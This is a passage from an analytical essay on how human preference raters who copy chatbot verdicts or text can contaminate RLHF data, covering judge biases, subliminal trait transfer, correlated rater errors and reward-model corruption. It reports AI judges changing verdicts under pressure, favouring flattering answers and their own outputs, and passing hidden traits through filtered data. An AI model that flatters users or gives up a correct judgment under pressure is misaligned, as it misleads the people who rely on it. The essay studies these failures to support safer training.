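The methods would mostly fail if someone tried them on preference comparisons. Pew Research Center, for instance, codes survey answers as probable AI if they contain phrases such as "As an AI" or are unusually formal, but a rater who only clicks on the better answer writes no text to check. That rater would also evade the typing test, which alone caught 37 of the 41 flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk in Zhang's study. The study also monitored how people moved sliders, perhaps the closest thing in the survey to marking a preference on a scale, but that test was not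 among the final five. One of the five was a hidden instruction that makes a model choose an unlikely answer, and a vendor could hide similar instructions in some comparisons. These would miss a rater who describes the two answers to a chatbot in their own words.

A dataset might also give itself away by agreeing too well with a chatbot. If honest raters agree with the chatbot on a share h of comparisons and contaminated labels always do, the expected agreement is

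agreement = c + (1 − c) × h

which rearranges to c = (agreement − h) / (1 − h). With h at 0.70 and an observed agreement of 0.76, c is 0.20. But if h is really 0.73, the same data give a c of only 0.11. Nobody can know h that precisely without a fresh group of raters who certainly worked alone, and in practice raters may consult several different models.

It isn't clear whether the rates of model use found in the writing studies would be too high or too low for rating work. Picking one of two short replies takes seconds, so a chatbot saves the rater little time. Comparing two long answers to a hard programming question properly may take half an hour, so the temptation to use a chatbot is much stronger. Professional raters stand to lose better-paid work than Mechanical Turk workers did, and their contracts may forbid AI use outright. But the OpenAI contractors faced the same threat, and some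 used AI anyway. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro, Cozzolino and colleagues expected workers to start using models for multiple-choice questions, if they weren't already, but did not measure this.

Even a reliable count of the raters who use AI would not settle c, because fast raters may produce more labels. Suppose 10% of raters copy every choice from a chatbot, work three times as fast as the rest and can take as many items as they like. Their share of the labels is then

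(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.25

So a tenth of the raters would supply a quarter of the dataset. Capping the number of items per rater would bring c back towards 10%, and c would be lower still if raters consulted a model only on difficult comparisons.

For commercial preference data, the evidence supports little more than that c is probably above zero in at least some projects. Figures such as 9% or 33% can be used to work out what contamination would do, but they are not estimates of how much of this data is contaminated. A lab or vendor could get a better estimate by having some of its raters label the same comparisons both at home and under supervision, then comparing the results.

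## Biases that pass from the assisting model into human labels

Copying a model's label does little harm unless the rater would have chosen a different one. These disagreements aren't random, because language models have fairly stable tendencies as judges. Copied labels carry those tendencies into data that the developer assumes is free of them.

Where the bias ends up depends on what the rater copies. A copied verdict goes into the preference labels. A copied justification affects any later use of the raters' reasons, for instance to train a model that writes critiques. The experiment in which Wu secretly swapped people's choices suggests that a written reason doesn't prove the rater thought about the comparison. People who missed the swap justified choices they had never made, and these justifications resembled the genuine ones in length and in the time they took. A rater who has adopted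 a chatbot's verdict could probably defend it just as sincerely. Example answers and prompts written with a chatbot become training material, and the next model learns to imitate them.

Most of the measurements below come from LLM judges working alone. They apply fully only to raters who pass on a model's output unchanged.

### Preference for its own text

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer passes a test. For failed tests, they compared how often each judge marked its own answers as passing with how often it did so for unrelated models' answers. The first rate divided by the second was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges.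 GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but its mistakes were rare, as it judged 97% of all tests correctly. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. In experiments with open-weight models, the bias was worst when the judge compared two answers directly, which is how most preference labels are made.

Some apparent self-preference is confusion about which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge model's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and checked whether the judge still voted for it. On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% chance of winning, only 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own a 44% chance,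 23 points more than it gave other models'. With this control, about half of the earlier results that the team reproduced were no longer statistically significant.

A strong model's preference for its own answers can also be justified, since they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that harmful self-preference persists mainly on problems that the judge gets wrong. This is a problem for human data because raters are most likely to ask for help with hard problems. The same paper finds that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces the harm, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on a test of instruction-following. Asking the chatbot to reason for longer is therefore not a dependable remedy.

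Raters could also cause the bias by how they word their question to the model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. The judges showed no self-preference when they weren't told the source. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A rater who pastes in two answers and adds "you wrote the first one" might therefore get a different verdict from one who leaves that out.

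### When the chatbot is related to the answers

A rater comparing an answer from Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, with one from another company's model might ask a Gemma chatbot which is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with older open-weight models from four families. Judges saw answers from related models but never their own. The study held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes any judge from a strong family look biased. All four families gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points of support when the judge was related. Controlling for quality with blind human verdicts didn't shrink the effect.

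Gemma gained the most. Its answers received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other three, enough to turn an average loss into a win. The other judges weren't all neutral, though, since a third of their comparisons set Gemma against the judge's own family. If the bias is equally strong in every pairing, a judge related to neither answer would have given Gemma about 48%, and the related judge's lift, L, is nearer 6.3 points. When raters copy a share c of the verdicts from the related chatbot, and would otherwise have judged as a neutral model does, Gemma's recorded support rises by

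c × L = 0.2 × 6.3 ≈ 1.3 points

for a c of 0.2. That sounds negligible, but on a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chat models, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points.

A chatbot related to neither answer would give neither one this advantage, but it would still bring its other tendencies, and it may not be neutral between a person's writing and a model's. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models usually chose products, papers and films described by another model more often than people did.

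In ordinary RLHF, both answers often come from the model in training. A related chatbot then cannot favour that model over an unrelated one, but its preference may still affect the labels. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured text they could predict easily, and that each word fragment of a related model's answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one from an unrelated model. Accounting for this predictability removed 61% of the estimated family effect. Given two answers from the same model, a related chatbot might therefore favour the more typical one, and labels copied from it would then reward the model for giving more typical answers. The study did not test this.

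*Play Favorites* (2025) finds the effect in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama also had the smallest lift in Awuni's experiment.

### Length and position

Length bias, or verbosity bias, means favouring a longer answer when the extra words add nothing. It used to be among the best-known faults of LLM judges, but it now seems small in at least some settings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias below 0.011 (zero means no bias) for all 21 judges it covers, including recent frontier models, on a set of chat questions called MT-Bench. The paper warns against assuming the same for other tasks.

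Longer answers are often better, so a test for length bias has to separate padding from completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses 50 pairs in which the longer answer only elaborates on the shorter one, and 25 in which the shorter answer is a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers in the first set and chose the complete answer 96% of the time in the second. A rater who copied Claude's choices on such pairs would, if anything, make the data less biased towards length.

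Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears. Awuni and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders, and the verdict changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Indecision alone can't explain this. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. The judges picked whichever answer came first 78% of the time. Newer models do much better: *Reliability without Validity* gives three Claude models an average position bias of 0.020, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 only 0.004.

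The harm from position bias depends on how the rating page orders the two answers, because a rater will probably paste them into the assisting model in the order shown. If the page shuffles them, the bias favours no particular model and mostly adds noise. If the new model's answer always appears on the left, an assisting model that favours the first answer will tilt the copied verdicts towards the new model.

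### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and it can distort a label in two ways. First, a rater who writes "I think A is better, don't you?" may just get that opinion back. Wu had language models compare pairs of answers, then pressured them to change their verdict. Across 13 models, they changed it in a median of 91.4% of cases. Most of the models had corrected the experimenter when calmly told that they had chosen the other answer, so they hadn't simply lost track of their choice.

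Here the label still follows the rater's opinion, but the chatbot gives the rater false confidence in it. A rater with only a slight preference may stop looking for reasons to change it. Two raters with opposite first impressions could each believe that a capable model agreed with them.

A second distortion is that the assisting model may favour answers that flatter the person in the conversation under review. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them more flattering and asked people and three commercial models to choose between the versions. The models chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, and people about half the time. If raters copied such verdicts, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to favour flattery, even if the raters themselves were indifferent to it.

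### Cultural and linguistic slant

A model has a cultural slant if its judgments fit the norms of some societies better than others. Rilla and colleagues warn that answers shaped by a model overrepresent the language and values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They base this on studies from 2023 and 2024, which tested older models, and there appears to be no comparable recent measurement for preference verdicts.

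Suppose a developer recruits raters from a community where people expect religious language after a death, and asks them whether a secular condolence is kind. Some raters ask a chatbot, which says nothing is missing from the message, and they submit its answer. Because the dataset records where the raters live, the chatbot's answer will look like the local view the developer paid for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

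A developer could try to find and remove the biases described so far, but some traits pass through data in which a reader can find no sign of them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often then names the owl as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction.

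Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and generally also when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues agree that full training transmits little from small datasets. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest add-on. But with a million lists from a teacher that preferred owls, a fully trained student named the owl 86% of the time. The effect isn't confined to LoRA, though a developer who trains all the weights may need far more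 data to produce it.

Ordinary prose can also carry a trait, which matters more for raters because they seldom write lists of numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, then removed anything about counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a more favourable set-up. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

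These transfers usually depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning both developed from the same pretrained weights. One explanation is that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, because of links inside the model that are unrelated to meaning. A student built on the same base has the same links, so learning the numbers also makes "owl" more likely. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Feng and colleagues found a weak effect across model families. After training on the same million lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57–80% for a Qwen student.

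Traits pass between model families more readily in natural language, probably because filtering leaves traces of them in the text. In a dataset from a teacher model that favoured Catholicism, filters had removed every open reference to the religion, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and used a stricter filter, student models named Catholicism about half as often.

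When raters write text with a chatbot, the chatbot's base model is therefore important. If a contractor uses the lab's own chatbot, and the lab is fine-tuning a new model from the same base, the text could transmit traits that no reader or filter would find. A chatbot from the same lab may still have a different base, because the lab may have pretrained a new one since. If the contractor uses a competitor's chatbot, the new model will mostly learn from the content of the text, including its style and any faint traces of opinion. The contamination share c matters in both cases. When Feng and colleagues diluted one of their natural-language datasets with clean answers, the transfer weakened, and at low values of c it vanished.

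A judge model can pass on a trait through its choices alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write lists of numbers and a judge model that favoured a particular animal choose between them. Training on these choices shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and reversing the labels shifted it away. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result using a judge's scores in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were tiny, about a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and they detected none when the judge and student came from different model families.

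Both studies calculated the judge's choices from the probabilities it gave to each text, whereas a rater copies the chatbot's written verdict. Labels from raters who judge for themselves would dilute the signal further. Hidden transmission is more plausible through copied text than through copied verdicts, where it currently looks like a much smaller problem than the verdicts' open biases.

### Human raters have biases too

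Human raters also favor long and flattering responses, so a rater who copies a chatbot may only be replacing their own biases with the model's. The fairest way to test this is to compare people and models that judged the same items.

| Option on offer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Product with an advert by GPT-4, not a person | 36% | 89% |
| Paper with an abstract by GPT-4, not a person | 61% | 78% |
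| Film with a summary by GPT-4, not a person | 58% | 70% |
| Answer rewritten to flatter the user | about 50% | about 75–85% |

The first three rows come from Laurito and colleagues and the last from Bharadwaj and colleagues. The models leaned further in every row, and for product adverts they leaned the opposite way from people. But Laurito's team had only 13 human judges, about six for each kind of item, and the models in both studies are now old. People and models hardly differed on film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

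The human figures in the last row may be slightly contaminated. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited these raters on Prolific and warned that they would reject submissions without a detailed justification, a requirement that can lead people to use a chatbot. Any copying from chatbots would have moved the human figures closer to the models', so the true gap could be wider.

The objection is right about some biases, such as a preference for lists. On Bharadwaj's test pairs, reward models favoured answers formatted as lists about as often as people did, so this preference in a dataset needn't have come from a chatbot. But the three commercial models differed most from people's choices on padding and vagueness. Although 21 judges showed low length bias on MT-Bench, that was a different test, so the result doesn't show that models judge padding better than people do.

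Other biases that raters pick up from a chatbot differ in kind from human biases. People who like flattery like it whichever company's model produced it, whereas a chatbot's preference for related models changes with the models being compared and can favor one developer over another. Human tastes also vary from one rater to the next, while raters who consult the same chatbot tend to pick up the same bias, which makes the errors harder to average out. A chatbot may also pass on a preference, such as a love of owls, through its choices between lists of numbers, and a human rater has no known way of doing this.

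## Why errors from a shared model do more harm than random errors

When several raters compare the same two answers, developers usually keep the majority verdict and expect the other raters to outvote anyone who makes a mistake. This works only if the raters make their mistakes on different comparisons. Raters who copy the same chatbot all repeat its mistakes, so copying can damage a dataset even when the chatbot judges better than the raters do.

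### A panel of five raters

Suppose five raters judge a comparison that has a right answer. Each works alone and is wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them are wrong, which has the probability

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four raters out of five. The panel errs 16.3% of the time, about half as often as a single rater.

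Now suppose two of the raters copy a chatbot that is wrong only 20% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, the panel already has two wrong votes and needs just one more from the other three raters, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. When the chatbot is right, all three of the others have to be wrong, with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The panel's error rate is

0.2 × 0.657 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.153

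or 15.3%, a slight improvement. If a third rater copies too, the chatbot's verdict always has a majority, and the panel errs 20% of the time. The third rater has swapped a 30% error rate for a 20% one and made the panel worse.

The table separates the two effects of copying. In the last column, the same raters also improve to a 20% error rate, but they still make their mistakes independently.

| Raters with a 20% error rate | Panel error if they copy one chatbot | Panel error if they err separately |
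|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 5.8% |

Similarly, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when employers or lenders screen applicants with a shared algorithm, it can make the group's decisions worse even if it is more accurate for each user alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a shared system can pool many separate estimates and do as well as the whole group, or better. In the example, three copiers would help the panel if the chatbot were wrong less than 16.3% of the time.

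Whether current models are that good depends on the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of comparisons. The models agreed with the reference labels 91–93% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but averaged only 71% agreement on a set about safety. If the panel of five copied the models, it would be more accurate on the first set, but its error rate would nearly double on the second.

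### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone errs on the same items. With ρ at 0.25, five raters carry as much information as 2.5 independent ones. n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 4 in this case, however many raters the developer adds.

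The correlation ρ between raters depends on how often they copy. Voting theorists have long studied groups in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, ρ is the square of that probability, because two votes are linked only when both voters follow the leader. If raters copy a chatbot on a random selection of items, the probability is the contamination share c, so ρ = c². If c is 0.2, ρ is 0.04, and five raters are still equivalent to 4.3 independent ones. If c is 0.5, ρ is 0.25, and an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a panel error rate of about 25% when the raters and the chatbot are each wrong 30% of the time.

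A low correlation can still be enough to spoil a large panel. When the chatbot is wrong, the correct votes come only from raters who did not copy it, and their share of the vote is

(1 − c) × 0.7

This falls below one half when c exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Below that threshold, a large enough panel gets the right answer even when the chatbot is wrong, but above it, adding raters only brings the panel's error rate closer to the chatbot's. Karge's general threshold gives the same figure, which corresponds to a correlation of just 0.08.

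Having raters consult different chatbots would help less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested come from different companies, but their errors on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.56, so together they are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

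In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same quality. People also share errors, and Kohli estimates that ten human raters are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on three such datasets.

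Unanimity also misleads quality control, which often checks a label by asking more people. Suppose a label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time both approve it. If they worked independently, the label has a 94% chance of being right. If both relied on the same chatbot's answer, the chance is only 80%, because the second approval adds no information. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system that wrongly assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label as such approvals accumulate.

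### How a reward model averages its labels

Many comparisons get only one label, so no other labels can outvote a mistake. Instead, the reward model averages across the thousands of similar comparisons it learns from. Verdicts copied from a shared model distort that average more than random errors do.

Suppose people prefer a plain answer to a padded one in a proportion p of comparisons. If random mistakes flip each label with probability ε, the recorded proportion is

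(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

With p at 0.55 and ε at 0.2, the recorded proportion preferring the plain answer is 0.53. The preference looks weaker but isn't reversed, and it won't be for any ε below one half. If raters instead copy a share c of their labels from a chatbot that always picks the padded answer, the recorded proportion is (1 − c)p. With c at 0.2, it is 0.44, and the reward model learns to favor padding. Narrower preferences reverse at a lower c. A c of just over 9% is enough to reverse this one, whereas it would take 32% if 73% of people preferred the plain answer.

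Training can amplify a small bias. The flattery figures from Bharadwaj and colleagues are roughly 50% for people and 80% for models. With c at 0.2, the recorded share would be 56%, and flattering answers would have a reward advantage of 0.24. In theory, RLHF multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by exp(advantage/β), where β is again the weight of the drift penalty. A model that flattered half the time before training would do so 92% of the time afterwards with β at 0.1, or 62% with β at 0.5.

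Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, saw this kind of effect when they gave simulated raters a stronger shared bias towards answers signed with certain names. DPO raised the model's use of the favoured signature from 50% to 96%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same mechanism for answers that endorse what the user believes. In their simulations, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

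### What happens when labels are swapped

Wu provides the most direct evidence on how corrupted labels affect a reward model, in a paper that covers human raters, LLM judges and reward models in turn.

The first experiment adapts a method from psychology for studying choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying that they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs.

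The 91% who didn't object gave different kinds of justification. In 21% of the swapped cases, the justification drew on the substituted answer. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substitute as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet. In another 35%, people still described their original choice, so they remembered something about it. Language models made these classifications, with manual checks on the sources of the justifications.

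In the second experiment, 15 language models chose between answers and were then told, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the other one. Nine of them accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some used their own written reasons to catch the error. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Models also accepted the claim more often when their first preference was weak.

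For the third experiment, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) as reward models on the same Anthropic dataset, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training pairs. Wu then measured how much higher, on average, each model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one in unaltered test pairs. This margin halved when 16% of the training pairs were swapped for DeBERTa, and when 33% were swapped for Gemma.

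The damage hardly showed in accuracy, which measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Its scores also came to depend more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed its preference on 23%. Reward models therefore seem to learn much of their preferences from close calls, which are also the cases where a judge is easiest to sway.

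Finally, Wu tested whether a damaged reward model picks worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and a clean reward model graded the picks. With clean labels, choosing from 64 raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50%, which is unsurprising because labels corrupted at that rate carry no information. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The clean model had an advantage in this test because the grader was another clean model.

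### Copied verdicts are not swapped labels

None of Wu's raters consulted a model, and a swapped label differs from a copied one. A swap always records the answer that the person rejected, whereas a chatbot agrees with the rater in some share h of comparisons. Copying therefore changes only

c × (1 − h)

of the labels. With h at 0.70, a c of one third changes 10% of them. Reaching the 16% that halved DeBERTa's margin would take a c of 0.54, and the 33% for Gemma would be out of reach even if raters copied every label. Larger reward models may tolerate still more, although Wu tested only two sizes. On this count, the experiment makes contamination look worse than it is.

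Other differences make real contamination more dangerous than random swaps. Raters probably consult a chatbot mostly on hard comparisons. Suppose 30% of comparisons are close, and raters copy half of their verdicts on those and none elsewhere. The overall c is only 0.15, but c among the close comparisons is 0.5, far above the 0.09 that could reverse a 55% preference. The copied labels would also tend to err in the same direction, because chatbots have stable biases as judges.

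This matters only if the chatbot has a consistent bias on those comparisons. If its verdicts on close calls are random, copying them adds ordinary noise. If the hard comparisons are programming problems that the chatbot understands better than the rater, copying improves the labels. Wu's result for close calls is also an extreme case, because the experiment reversed every one of them. Copying a chatbot would do the same only if the chatbot disagreed with people on every close comparison.

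Real contamination might be even harder to notice than Wu's swaps. Wu did not swap the test labels, so accuracy fell at least a little, but developers usually take test labels from the same raters as the training labels. If those raters copy a consistent chatbot's verdicts, the reward model can learn to predict them, and its measured accuracy may go up.

### How much noise training can tolerate

In several studies, preference training still worked well when some labels were randomly wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy. As in Wu's experiment, their confidence fell more than their accuracy, with predicted preferences moving towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports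 a RewardBench score of 0.80 with 25% random label noise, close to the score without noise, and 0.53 when all the labels were random.

The trained language model is somewhat more sensitive to wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO on summaries and dialogue and measured the trained model's win rate against the starting model. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, training still improved the model overall.

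Gao and colleagues also tested three kinds of error, two of which occur mostly when the answers are close in quality, and found that all three did about the same damage at the same error rate. This seems to contradict Wu's finding about close calls, but the results probably differ because Gao's simulated raters still chose the better answer more often than not, however close the comparison, whereas Wu reversed all the closest ones. Errors on close calls may therefore do unusual harm only when they consistently favour the wrong answer, and a chatbot with a stable bias could produce such errors.

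*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) improved a reward model by flipping the labels in the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength. The result probably doesn't contradict this section's argument. The method was designed to find labels that were already wrong, so flipping them corrected the data.

### What noise-robust methods assume

Some training methods try to correct for wrong labels. Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumes that each label is flipped with the same known probability ε, below one half. If L is the ordinary penalty for a recorded label and L′ is the penalty for the opposite label, the method uses

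((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the penalty that the true label would have given. But the bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 when 20% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting those factors takes about 3 and 25 times as much data.

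Newer methods try to identify wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspicious labels less weight. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, its win rate against a model trained by DPO on clean labels stayed between 53% and 55%. Ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels fell from a 46% win rate to 35% against the same model. At most half of the labels the method flagged were flipped, so it reduces their weight instead of reversing them.

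Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate error probability for each pair of answers instead of assuming a single error rate. The estimate depends on the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and how far apart their scores are. This suits raters who make more mistakes on long or close comparisons. However, swapping the two answers doesn't change the estimate, so the method can model errors as common when lengths differ, but not as favouring the longer answer.

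Such corrections assume that errors are independent once the method has accounted for the features it models. Knowing that one label wrongly favoured the padded answer must not make it more likely that the next one does too. Verdicts copied from the same chatbot break this assumption because they share its bias.

Methods that estimate each rater's reliability have a similar weakness. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard tool since 1979, does this from the pattern of agreement among raters and assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. Raters who copy one chatbot agree with one another, so the method could wrongly rate them as the most reliable. On one of Kohli's datasets, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote at 72.0%.

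A developer can correct for a shared bias once they have identified it. The method of Ferrara and colleagues estimates how much each rater favours a chosen feature, such as length, and keeps that preference out of what the language model learns. It removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO produced with the planted signatures. On data from 227 real raters, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that DPO caused.

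The method can identify how raters differ, so it might expose a minority who copy a chatbot with a marked bias. It cannot identify a bias that all raters share, because the labels would look the same if the feature they favor really did make answers better. If every rater copied the same chatbot equally often, the developer would need labels from outside the group, such as the small set of trusted examples that Hossain and colleagues recommend for finding mistakes that judges share.

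## What is lost when many people consult the same models

Many questions that raters answer have no right answer, and a developer may want to know how much people differ on them. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of responses that occurs because many people consulted the same or similar models. It can happen without anyone giving a wrong answer.

Variety can mean variety of wording, variety of ideas or the spread of judgments. Suppose 100 raters score the chatbot's reply to the grieving man from 0 to 10 for kindness and explain their scores. Variety of wording is how differently they phrase their explanations, which researchers measure by counting shared words and phrases. Variety of ideas is how many different reasons they give. Researchers usually estimate it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.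 The spread of judgments is how far apart the scores are, measured by their standard deviation. Raters who ask a chatbot to polish their explanations may keep their own scores and reasons but end up sounding alike, while raters who copy the chatbot's score and justify it themselves may all give the same number but sound quite different.

### How copying changes the spread of scores

Let the scores that people choose have mean m_h and standard deviation s_h, and let the copied scores have mean m_m and standard deviation s_m. If a share c of the scores is copied, the variance of the whole set (the square of its standard deviation) is

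(1 − c)s_h² + c·s_m² + c(1 − c)(m_h − m_m)²

The first two terms average the variance within each group, and the third adds the effect of any distance between the groups. With a human standard deviation of 2, a model standard deviation of 0.5, equal means and a c of 0.4, the variance is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 2.5

and the standard deviation is 1.58. The developer gets the right average but concludes that people agree more than they do.

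If the means differ, the loss may not show in the standard deviation. Suppose people average 5 and the chatbot averages 8. The third term adds 0.24 × 9 = 2.16 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 2.16, above the true figure of 2. But only 60 of the 100 raters have given their own view, and the other 40 scores are close to 8. A view that 5% of people hold and the chatbot never gives would appear in 3% of the answers, a serious loss for anyone looking for minority views, as in a public consultation.

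This calculation treats the raters who copy as a random selection, which they may not be. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that Prolific participants who were new to the site, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI writing help. A dataset could therefore lose more of some groups' views than of others'.

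### What happens to people's writing

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a study by EPFL and Prolific researchers, found that summaries its classifier labelled as synthetic were more alike than those it labelled as human. Their homogeneity score was 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the human-labelled summaries. On BERTScore, a second measure of similarity, they scored 91.4, compared with 87.4. Some of this similarity may reflect quality, because the synthetic summaries also kept more of the abstract's essential keywords (40.1% against 31.2%). The classifier may also have picked out the most uniform texts, since it had learned to recognise a model's style.

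The measures that reduced model use had no detectable effect on homogeneity. This is unsurprising because a fall in use of 12 percentage points should lower the average score by only about two points.

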